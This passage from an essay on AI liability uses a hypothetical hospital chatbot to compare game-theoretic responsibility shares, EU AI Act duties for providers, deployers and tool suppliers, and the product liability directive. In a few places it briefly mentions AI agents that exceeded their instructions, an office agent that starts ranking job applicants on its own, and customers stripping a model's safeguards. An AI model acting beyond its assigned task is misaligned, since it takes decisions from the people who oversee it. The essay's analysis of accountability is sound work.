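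The three questions can have very different answers. In one example, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Guard 3 moves last and has seen what the others did. Before anyone moves, guard 3 has a share of 2/3 and the others have 1/6 each, as in the hospital case. If guard 1 loads, guard 2 holds his fire and guard 3 shoots, guard 3 has all of the responsibility in the sense that he could knowingly have saved the prisoner at that point. But if he shot only because guard 1 had loaded the gun, guards 1 and 3 each have a causal share of 1/2.

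This approach sensibly rewards the volunteer for taking an easy precaution. If the volunteer had published the limit in a line of documentation and the hospital had ignored it, the hospital, like the developer, could have prevented the injury on its own. The developer and the hospital would then each have a share of one half, and the volunteer's share would fall from 1/6 to 0. Baier and colleagues warn that their values compare players within one game and are not meant for comparisons between models, so a company's shares from different incidents shouldn't be added together.

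*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the game approach to uncertain results. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash would still have been 0.12, so the cars are responsible for only the remaining 0.88. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able to stop. Similarly, in the hospital example, one percentage point of risk would have remained whatever anyone did, so it isn't included in anyone's share.

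The result for the cars is reasonable once they are at the junction. It looks less reasonable if we consider earlier decisions, because fitting the first car with worse brakes would have reduced its responsibility for not braking. This would be a problem for a measure of moral responsibility, but Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise that.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for AI agents. It measures a party's contribution as the drop in the probability of harm if that party's decisions alone were replaced, and counts the contribution only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that had the power to close the gap, such as those that set standards or certify products. The foreseeability test is useful because it judges a company by what it should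 have known. But changing one party's decisions at a time brings back the fishermen's problem. If we consider only the three omissions in the simple hospital case, the volunteer and the hospital both score 0, because neither could have prevented the injury alone. The rule also doesn't fix how much responsibility should go to institutions, because it defines their share as whatever is left over.

### Causal power is not wrongdoing

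The developer's share is 59 per cent because its repair would have helped most. With the same probabilities and costs, its share would be the same whether it had broken a promise to make the repair or had never owed anyone a repair. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions. They write that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that whether he acted wrongly depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed. Friedenberg and Halpern compare alternatives, but they leave out how far each party departed from a legal standard.

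Other proposals use more than causation. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but they don't specify how to weight these factors. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) would make shares proportional to how much each party's intent shaped the harmful output, so a customer who strips the safeguards from a model takes on part of the developer's share. That suits deliberate tampering better than the hospital case, in which everyone meant well. The study of mock jurors drew on a psychological model in which blame for an accident depends on whether a person had an obligation to prevent it and was able to. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, while reviewing earlier definitions, that even judgements about what counts as a cause depend partly on what is normal. An engineer who treats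 a causal share as the measure of guilt therefore leaves out most of the argument.

The numbers are also hard to get. One could estimate the effect of the developer's repair by running the old and repaired models on thousands of patients' messages. But that test would not show whether a busy hospital would have read a warning if someone had published one. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody observes a party's causal contribution directly. In their experiments, monitors could often predict an agent's failure from the early steps of its task. Such predictions are useful for stopping the agent, but predicting a failure is easier than dividing responsibility for it among companies.

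Uncertainty about the inputs may make the shares unfair to particular parties. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated groups of agents and computed Shapley shares from imperfect estimates of how the agents behaved. Using the best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They also tried a cautious method inspired by the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This method never assigned an agent too much blame, but it left more blame unassigned as the estimates got worse.

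Another objection is that these methods can penalise people for helping. Qi and colleagues point out that with the Shapley value, those who contribute more to a task may get more of the blame. For example, the volunteer, who gave up evenings to write a filter to protect strangers, gets about 20 per cent, while a programmer who never wrote one gets no share. The volunteer's share comes from the missing warning and not from the filter, but only somebody who has published a filter can forget to include the warning.

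Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. No method can divide exactly the total blame, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to those who contributed nothing, and ensure that a party never gets more blame for behaving in a way that improves the result. The Shapley value meets the first three conditions, so it fails the last. In one of their simulations, an agent could override a partner's damaging mistakes, but doing this as well as possible did not minimize its Shapley blame. Their alternative method rewards good performance more reliably but assigns less blame in total.

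Perhaps we should give up the condition that the shares must add up. *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021) argues that it is a mistake to imagine a fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome. How responsible one party is depends on its own relation to the outcome, not on how responsible anyone else is. This fits Kiener's view that the engineer and the car owner are each answerable for the whole crash. The philosopher David Cooper made a related point in 1968 by comparing collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them. If these views are right, finding a second culprit doesn't make the first one less guilty. Compensation is different because a patient's losses do come to a definite sum, which courts have their own rules for dividing.

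### Uses that survive

The calculation still helps people find out what they disagree about. If the developer puts its own share at 20 per cent and the hospital puts the developer's share at 80, they can compare their lists of parties, probabilities and values of N. They may find that they agree about the model's faults and differ only over whether nurses were available. Repeating the calculation with different assumptions also shows which conclusions depend on them. The volunteer's exact share changes, but under nearly every set of assumptions, publishing the limit would have reduced it or left it at zero.

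The formulas may be most useful before anything has gone wrong. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. A component has degree 1 for keeping the system safe if its failure alone is enough to cause harm. If the hospital relies only on a repaired model, the model has degree 1 for the patient's safety. If there is also a published limit and the hospital acts on it, every party's degree falls to 1/2, which means no single failure would expose the patient. The hospital could work this out before opening the service, without knowing any probabilities.

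## How regulation assigns duties before harm occurs

Before opening a service, a hospital can work out how many failures would expose a patient, but nobody has to do this unless a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, imposes the fullest set of such duties. It follows the pattern of EU product safety law, in which a named party must assess a risky product before anyone uses it. Other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive, cover compensation after an injury.

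### Roles under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of its online edition of the Act, defines providers and deployers. A provider can have someone else develop the system or model, as long as the provider puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers, so a patient who types a question at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

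The hospital is clearly a deployer. It is probably also a provider, because it combined a model, a filter and its own instructions into a chatbot and launched it under its own name. Under the Act, an organisation that builds a system for its own use puts it into service, just as a seller does.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product that needs an independent assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. Or it can serve a purpose on the Act's list, which includes recruitment, education and the triage of emergency patients. A chatbot that tells patients when to seek care could qualify either way, though a hospital's lawyers might argue that it only gives general information. The rest of this section assumes that the chatbot is high-risk.

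The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. These rules are stricter for the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible "systemic risk" to health, safety or society.

| Party | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, document and test the system, have it assessed before release | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
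| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs, report serious incidents | Same dates |
| Supplier of a tool or component for a high-risk system | Agree in writing what information and help the provider will get | Same dates |
| Author of a free and open-source tool | No written agreement required | – |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform the firms that build on it | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
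| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Same dates |

### The duties in the hospital case

*Article 16* would require the hospital, as provider, to meet the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system and put the chatbot through an assessment before launching it. The technical requirements include managing risks throughout the system's life and reaching an appropriate level of accuracy. A conscientious hospital would surely have tested the chatbot with a few questions in Portuguese. But for most uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

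The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the hospital could not leave the chatbot to run unsupervised. A nurse would not necessarily have to read every answer, because deployers may organise oversight as they like, provided they carry out the measures that the provider specified. Here the hospital would be both provider and deployer, so it would be following its own instructions.

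The deployer's duties after an incident are more demanding. It must immediately report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, to the provider and the authorities. It must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that even correct use creates a risk.

The developer of a general-purpose model must give firms that build on it information about what the model can and can't do. The most capable models are also covered by a voluntary code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the four risks that the code requires developers of these models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These assessments are unlikely to reveal a tendency to underrate casually described chest pain, so the hospital would have to learn about it from the model's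 documentation.

### When a change makes someone the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways for a deployer or anyone else to become the provider of a high-risk system. They can put their own name on the system. They can modify it substantially, which means making a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Or they can give a system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it so.

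No one needs to touch the code for that last rule to apply. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose chatbot to a recruiting tool. The tool sends the chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system merely by using the chatbot for this. It is less clear what happens if the company buys the chatbot for all its staff and somebody in human resources uses it to summarise CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. (The series his paper belongs to had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in where that threshold lies.)

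The rules are more lenient about changes to a general-purpose model itself. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, Commission guidance treats whoever modifies a model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, the provider's duties cover only the modification. A hospital that further trained a model on its own patient letters would probably not take on the developer's duties, though it would still be responsible for the chatbot.

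When someone else becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that status but has to help the new one. Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 specify that it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give the new provider access for testing. The hospital lacked this help. If the developer had sold its model as part of a finished chat system, it would have had to tell the hospital about the urgent symptoms.

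The duty to help has a large exception, which applies if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer could write "not for medical use" in its terms without explaining why. A hospital that ignored the warning would be at fault, but it would also be running a medical service without crucial information about the system. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 may limit this tactic. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the draft, a general-purpose system can still count as high-risk despite a disclaimer if the provider's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a developer that advertised its system to hospitals would struggle to claim that it had excluded them.

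The rules on modification also work poorly when AI systems feed into one another. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, with looser alarm thresholds for those rated low-risk. The vendor of the risk system then releases an update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. Because the vendor declared such updates in advance, this is probably not a substantial modification. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system, which nobody has changed, may miss patients it would previously have caught. The hospital could become less safe even though every vendor complied with the Act.

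### Written agreements and the volunteer's exemption

Article 25 also applies to tool builders. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies it with a system, model, tool, service, component or process to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act's introductory text (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 88*) includes suppliers of model testing and evaluation among these third parties. A company that sold the hospital a safety filter, or a set of tests for one, would therefore be covered.

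The 2026 amendments added AI models to this list and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had reported in March that members of the European Parliament were pressing for both changes. The parties still negotiate the content of the agreement themselves, so a small clinic may get little more than the supplier's standard terms. The EU's AI Office can publish voluntary model clauses to help.

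The volunteer has no agreement with the hospital and doesn't need one, because the rule exempts anyone who makes tools or components, other than general-purpose models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. Requiring a signed contract with everyone who downloads a file would be absurd. The hospital, as provider, must still ensure that the whole chatbot complies, including the free parts.

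However, the exemption doesn't cover code put online without a licence. The Act's introductory text also denies open-source exceptions to components that someone sells or otherwise makes money from, for instance through paid technical support. A licence that forbids medical use may not qualify either, because the usual definition of open source rules out such restrictions. A volunteer who tried to prevent misuse through the licence could end up with more legal duties than one who allowed any use.

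The amended Act defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which describes the filter well. The filter might therefore also be a high-risk system in its own right, if it is a trained classifier and the chatbot is a medical device that needs independent assessment. But Article 25 would then treat the chatbot's manufacturer, again the hospital, as the provider if the filter goes into service under the hospital's name. The volunteer's simpler program, which looks for a fixed list of phrases, probably isn't an AI system.

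So the Act would not have required the volunteer to mention Portuguese. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says only that developers of free tools should be encouraged to publish standard documentation such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and how it was tested. The ACM code sets a higher standard for the volunteer than the law does. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring anyone who publishes a safety tool to state what they tested it on. This would need no contract and take only a few minutes, but it would be hard to enforce against anonymous publishers and might deter some people from publishing.

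### What applies now

Article 25 is in the part of the Act that the EU has postponed. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the high-risk rules from August 2026 to the later dates in the table. The requirements for agreements with suppliers, disclosure of known failures and oversight by deployers have been enacted, but none is binding yet.

The official reason is that companies had no technical standards to follow and many countries had not set up their authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than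 real" because they mainly buy time.

A system that enters service before the new high-risk rules apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that launched its chatbot today could therefore avoid the rules by making no significant changes to its design. This gives the hospital a reason not to improve the chatbot, even though lack of improvement is the service's main problem.

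The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, chatbots have generally had to disclose that they are machines. The hospital must also support its staff's understanding of AI, but under the 2026 amendments it need not guarantee any particular level.

The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it by releasing a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces it. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to produce such material. The maker of an image generator therefore can't defend itself by saying it only supplied a tool, but an advertising agency that uses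 the same generator for posters doesn't break the ban. If someone gets round the safeguards, the correction reasonably expected of the provider depends partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open-source.

### Tools that an agent finds for itself

The Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this works less well for AI agents, because the risks depend on an agent's tools and setting, not all of which a model provider can foresee. Suppose the hospital replaced its chatbot with an agent that could also book appointments and consult an outside drug database. The company behind the database would not supply the model or the agent, or deploy either one. The Act would cover it, if at all, as a third-party supplier.

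But the rule on written agreements works only if the provider knows its suppliers. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent works out its own way to a goal and can enlist other AI systems, some of them untrustworthy. If it finds a drug database during a conversation with a patient, no written agreement will cover that database. The hospital could restrict the agent to a list of approved tools covered by written agreements, but this would make the agent less capable.

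It is also unclear who the provider is when an agent starts doing high-risk work on its own. For example, a general office agent asked to clear a manager's inbox might begin ranking job applicants. Schnurr notes that Article 25 depends on someone having changed the system's purpose, and in this case there may be no such person.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that disclosure duties are not enough when responsibility is so scattered, and that occasional checks leave regulators badly equipped to oversee agents or intervene. Risk management would have to continue while the agent is in use. CERRE (2025) similarly calls for more cooperation and information-sharing after release, and for attention to the cloud and model platforms that host many models, which the Act hardly considers. A platform that listed tools for agents could at least require builders to state their tools' known limits. That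 requirement would also cover the volunteer's filter, without the volunteer needing a contract with every hospital.

### When a weak rule makes things worse

Legislators might regulate only the firms that adapt AI for a particular use, since that is where people get hurt. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, 2025) examines this idea using a game with three players: a regulator, a general-purpose developer and a specialist company. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then builds the technology and chooses how much to invest in its safety and performance. Finally, the specialist adapts the technology for a particular field and can improve its safety and performance further. The companies bargain in advance over how to split the revenue.

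They found that a weak safety rule for the specialist alone can leave the final product less safe than no rule at all. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Ignore performance, and suppose that customers pay 12 for each unit of safety in the final product, which the companies share equally. Contributing x units costs a company x². If D is the developer's contribution and S the specialist's, then

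developer's profit = 6 × (D + S) − D²

specialist's profit = 6 × (D + S) − S².

Without a rule, each company contributes 3 units of safety, because another unit would cost it more than the 6 that unit brings in. The product therefore has 6 units. Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 5.

| Rule | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
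|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 6 | 27 | 27 |
| Specialist must deliver at least 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Developer must contribute at least 4, and specialist must deliver at least 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 |

The rule makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeded the minimum. The developer moves first and knows that the specialist must reach a safety level of 5 regardless, so it can contribute nothing, save its costs and still collect half the revenue. The specialist makes up the difference because a profit of 5 is better than leaving the market. In this example, any minimum between 4.5 and 6 reduces safety, while one below 4.5 changes nothing.

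A minimum above 6 for the specialist alone does raise safety, but leaves the specialist with hardly any profit. The rule for both companies, shown in the last row, is more attractive. Each company would gladly contribute more if it could be sure the other would too, and the rule gives them that assurance. Laufer and colleagues likewise found that well-placed standards for both companies can increase safety and benefit the companies.

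These results depend on the strong assumptions that safety is a single quantity, that penalties are strict enough to ensure compliance, and that each company can predict how the other will respond. My example also assumes that customers notice safety and pay for it, and that a specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. Those two assumptions fail in the hospital's case, because the hospital didn't know how safe its chatbot was and no filter can fully repair a model that misjudges symptoms. So the results are more useful as a warning about incentives than as a forecast of what any law will do.

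The EU regulates both general-purpose models and specialists, though currently its duties for general-purpose models apply and most of those for specialists do not. But the exception for developers who rule out high-risk uses comes closer to the dangerous case of regulating specialists alone, because it lets a developer leave all compliance to whoever adapts its system.

Some American states also have separate rules for developers and deployers. Colorado's 2024 law required both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Developers had to give deployers documentation of known limits, while deployers had to assess the system's impact and tell the people affected. The law's grounds of discrimination included limited proficiency in English, so it would have fit the Portuguese patient's case unusually well. In 2025, before the law took effect, the legislature postponed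 it to the end of June 2026. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 also covers developers and deployers, but its main prohibitions are on building or using AI with the intent to cause particular harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. It would hardly apply to a hospital, a developer and a volunteer who all meant well.

### Duties upstream and downstream

The first reason to put duties on developers is that they may know about faults that others don't. In the hospital case, only the developer had seen the model underrate urgent symptoms. The developer could also have fixed the fault once for every customer, while a hundred hospitals would each have had to discover it and build their own protection. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that developers can do more than the many firms downstream to reliably prevent models from reproducing sensitive training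 data. They add that American software companies have sometimes left users to manage risks that the users had little practical control over.

Deployers know things that no developer can. The hospital knew which languages its patients spoke, whether a nurse was available at night and how far away the nearest emergency department was. It also decided whether to open the service. A developer that had to guard against every possible use might refuse to serve hospitals, or make its model so cautious that it sent everybody to the emergency department.

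Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, would keep the organisation that uses the AI chiefly responsible, but would also give regulators power over its suppliers. This seems right for the hospital, provided the suppliers' main duty is to pass on what they know. The hospital should have to test the chatbot in Portuguese, because only the hospital had reason to think of it. The developer should have to disclose that the model underrates casually described symptoms, even if its terms say "not for medical use".

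## Who pays after harm: developers, component suppliers and certifiers

The patient in the hospital case already has a damaged heart and needs money for treatment and lost earnings. Liability law decides who has to pay, and that may not be whoever is to blame. Some rules make a careful company pay for an injury its product caused. Others let a careless person avoid paying because the victim can't prove the case or because the law exempts that kind of supplier.

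### Negligence and the price of a precaution

A negligence claim fails unless the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. Hospitals owe one to their patients, and companies generally owe one to people their products may physically injure. It is much less certain that someone who gives code away to strangers owes one.

If there is a duty, the court asks whether a reasonable person would have taken the precaution that the defendant left out. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York harbour. A party is careless if

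B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. The volunteer could have written the warning about Portuguese in a minute, so leaving it out looks careless even if P was small. In court, the volunteer would do better to argue that there was no duty, or that the hospital would have ignored the warning.

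*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI company in a common-law country can be liable even if nobody could have foreseen exactly what its system would do, because the kind of harm must be foreseeable but not the exact way it comes about. The public already knows of AI agents that exceeded their instructions, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. A hospital, for example, can predict that some of an AI system's answers will be wrong even though it can't predict which ones. This makes Matthias's responsibility gap narrower in court than in philosophy.

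Deployers have also tried to blame the software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The Workday ruling matters more to tool builders because it may let an injured person sue a supplier directly.

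### The cheapest avoider

Economists tend to focus on preventing future accidents rather than responding to past ones. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to take the cheapest precaution, and nobody spends money on a more expensive one.

In the hospital case, the cheapest avoider depends on how many hospitals use the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hospital has a 1 per cent chance per year of an injury costing €1 million, an expected loss of €10,000. The developer could prevent that year's injuries at every hospital by repairing the model for €200,000. Or each hospital could prevent its own injuries for €5,000 by testing the chatbot and having nurses answer in any language where it fails.

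| Hospitals using the model | Expected loss | Developer's repair | Precautions at every hospital | Cheapest avoider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €100,000 | €200,000 | €50,000 | The hospitals |
| 40 | €400,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 | Equal |
| 100 | €1,000,000 | €200,000 | €500,000 | The developer |

With 100 hospitals, both precautions cost less than the loss they prevent, so a court that applied Hand's formula to each party separately could find the developer and all the hospitals negligent. Under Calabresi's rule, only the developer would be liable. With ten hospitals, the repair costs more than the injuries, so the developer would not be negligent for skipping it, although it could still have told the hospitals about the fault.

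The volunteer's warning would have cost almost nothing, but it would have protected nobody unless the hospital read it and spent the €5,000. A duty to inform therefore suits the volunteer much better than liability for the loss. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff revised the rule to assign the loss to whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them. This supports making the developer pay, because only the developer knew about the weakness.

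Judges rarely have figures this clear, and the rule can make someone who did nothing wrong bear the loss. It also works less well when harm depends on several parties acting together. But it explains why lawmakers might make a company pay without accusing it of wrongdoing.

### Software as a product

Under strict product liability, the injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Europe has had such a rule since 1985, but lawyers disagreed over whether it covered software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles this by classifying software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers.

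The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial later modification or update may bring one under the new rules. Such a change can come from an AI system's continued learning.

The hospital probably counts as a manufacturer too, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the rules also cover free products and publicly funded services. Its lawyers might reply that the chatbot only supplied information, which, like the text of an e-book, is not a product under the directive. The patient could answer that the harm came from running a program that produced the advice. That argument seems stronger, but no court has yet had to decide.

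A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Judges must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of the people it is meant for and its likely effects when used with other products. A warning can't by itself make an unsafe product safe. Liability law therefore requires more of a company that sells a medical chatbot than the disclosure that professional codes emphasise. Even a formal proof that the chatbot meets its builder's specification wouldn't settle whether it is defective, because the court compares it with what the public is entitled to expect.

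When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, judges must also consider any failure to do so. The directive's introductory text gives a smoke alarm as an example. A company that sells a safety filter can hardly argue in court that the filter is neutral, because the judge must consider whether it prevented the damage it was meant to prevent.

The filter didn't produce the dangerous advice, just as a faulty smoke alarm doesn't start the fire. But product liability depends on what would have happened without the defect, so the right comparison is with a working alarm. If a company had sold the hospital a defective filter, it couldn't escape liability by pointing out that the patient would have been no better off with no filter.

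### Sold components and free ones

Suppose a company had sold the hospital the filter. Under the directive, if a defective component makes the whole product defective, the makers of both are liable for the same damage. American law has a similar rule, and it also makes suppliers liable if they take a substantial part in fitting a sound component into a product that turns out to be dangerous.

The component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the larger product or in the instructions it received from that product's manufacturer. A filter company that had clearly sold its filter for use only in English could blame the hospital for offering the chatbot in Portuguese. If the company had advertised protection for "all your patients", the same filter might be defective.

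The directive exempts the volunteer because it doesn't cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository doesn't change this. If the hospital builds the volunteer's filter into its service, the patient can claim from the hospital for the filter's defects but not from the volunteer.

The exemption ends when somebody supplies the software for a price, or in exchange for personal data that they use for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Borderline cases worry small suppliers. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant about to test his first app with outside users, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. He suspects that the business setting matters more than whether the tool is free. The directive's definition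 of commercial supply includes products supplied free of charge, which supports his view.

The exemption applies only to this form of strict liability. National negligence law still applies to the volunteer, and so does any moral duty to mention Portuguese. Lawmakers adopted the exemption to avoid discouraging research and innovation, not because they found that volunteers do no wrong. They could exempt volunteers because somebody else remains liable to the patient.

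The directive also limits liability to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. A Portuguese speaker who got worse answers than other patients but suffered no injury would also have no claim under these rules.

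### Proving that software was defective

A patient who sues over an AI system rarely knows how it works. Under the directive, someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. This will help patients less than it might have, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how a language model works internally to prove this difficulty. Defendants can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

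The directive largely removes the advantage a company could gain in disclosure by not testing its product. A company that never tested its filter on Portuguese has no embarrassing results to hand over. But to escape liability because a defect was undiscoverable, a manufacturer must prove that nobody could have found it with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere at the time, whatever the company itself knew. That would be hard to prove here, since anyone could have tested the filter with a few messages in Portuguese.

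According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, so a system's ability to learn is no general excuse. For physical injuries, this closes much of the responsibility gap over compensation, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. A gap remains if the manufacturer can show that the defect was undiscoverable, unless the country where the patient lives has removed that defence.

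### Several defendants and one bill

When several parties are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly liable, so the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. The one that pays can then try to recover part of it from the others under national law. Many American states limit joint liability, so some or all defendants pay only for their own share of the fault.

The difference matters most when somebody can't pay. Suppose the patient's losses are €600,000 and a court assigns half to the developer, a fifth to the company that sold the filter, and the rest to the hospital. The developer then goes bankrupt.

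| Situation | Patient receives | Developer pays | Filter company pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | €600,000 | €300,000 | €120,000 | €180,000 |
| Developer bankrupt, separate shares | €300,000 | 0 | €120,000 | €180,000 |
| Developer bankrupt, joint liability | €600,000 | 0 | €120,000 | €480,000 |
| The same, but the hospital has waived claims against the filter company | €600,000 | 0 | 0 | €600,000 |

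In the third row, the hospital pays €300,000 more than its own share of the fault, though some legal systems would divide the bankrupt developer's share between the other two parties. Joint liability can be hard on a solvent party, but if each party owed only its own share, the patient would bear the €300,000 loss despite having had no say in choosing the developer. The hospital could at least have checked its suppliers' finances and insurance.

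The last row reflects a special rule for small software companies. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product may agree by contract never to seek reimbursement from that company for compensation the manufacturer has paid. The rule is meant to protect innovation, but the patient can still sue the small company directly. For a start-up that sells safety filters, this waiver may be the most important term in the contract, because one serious injury could cost more than the company has ever earned.

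### Uneven national laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria's draft reached parliament on 23 October, but on 4 December Januschewsky could still find no government bill. According to Drug & Device Law (2026), Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress by September, while France had set up a working group but published no text.

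If a country misses the deadline, a patient there usually can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges should interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an old statute may still not cover software. A public hospital could be easier to sue, because people can sometimes rely on a clear directive against the state.

The directive lets countries be stricter or more lenient only where it specifies. Still, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that countries' draft laws differ on undiscoverable defects, compensation for non-material harm such as pain, and disclosure. The law firm expects some claimants may choose where to sue based on these differences.

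### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. Unlike the product liability rules, it would have let companies as well as individuals claim, for any kind of damage that national law recognised. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

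In October 2026 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in which the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation.

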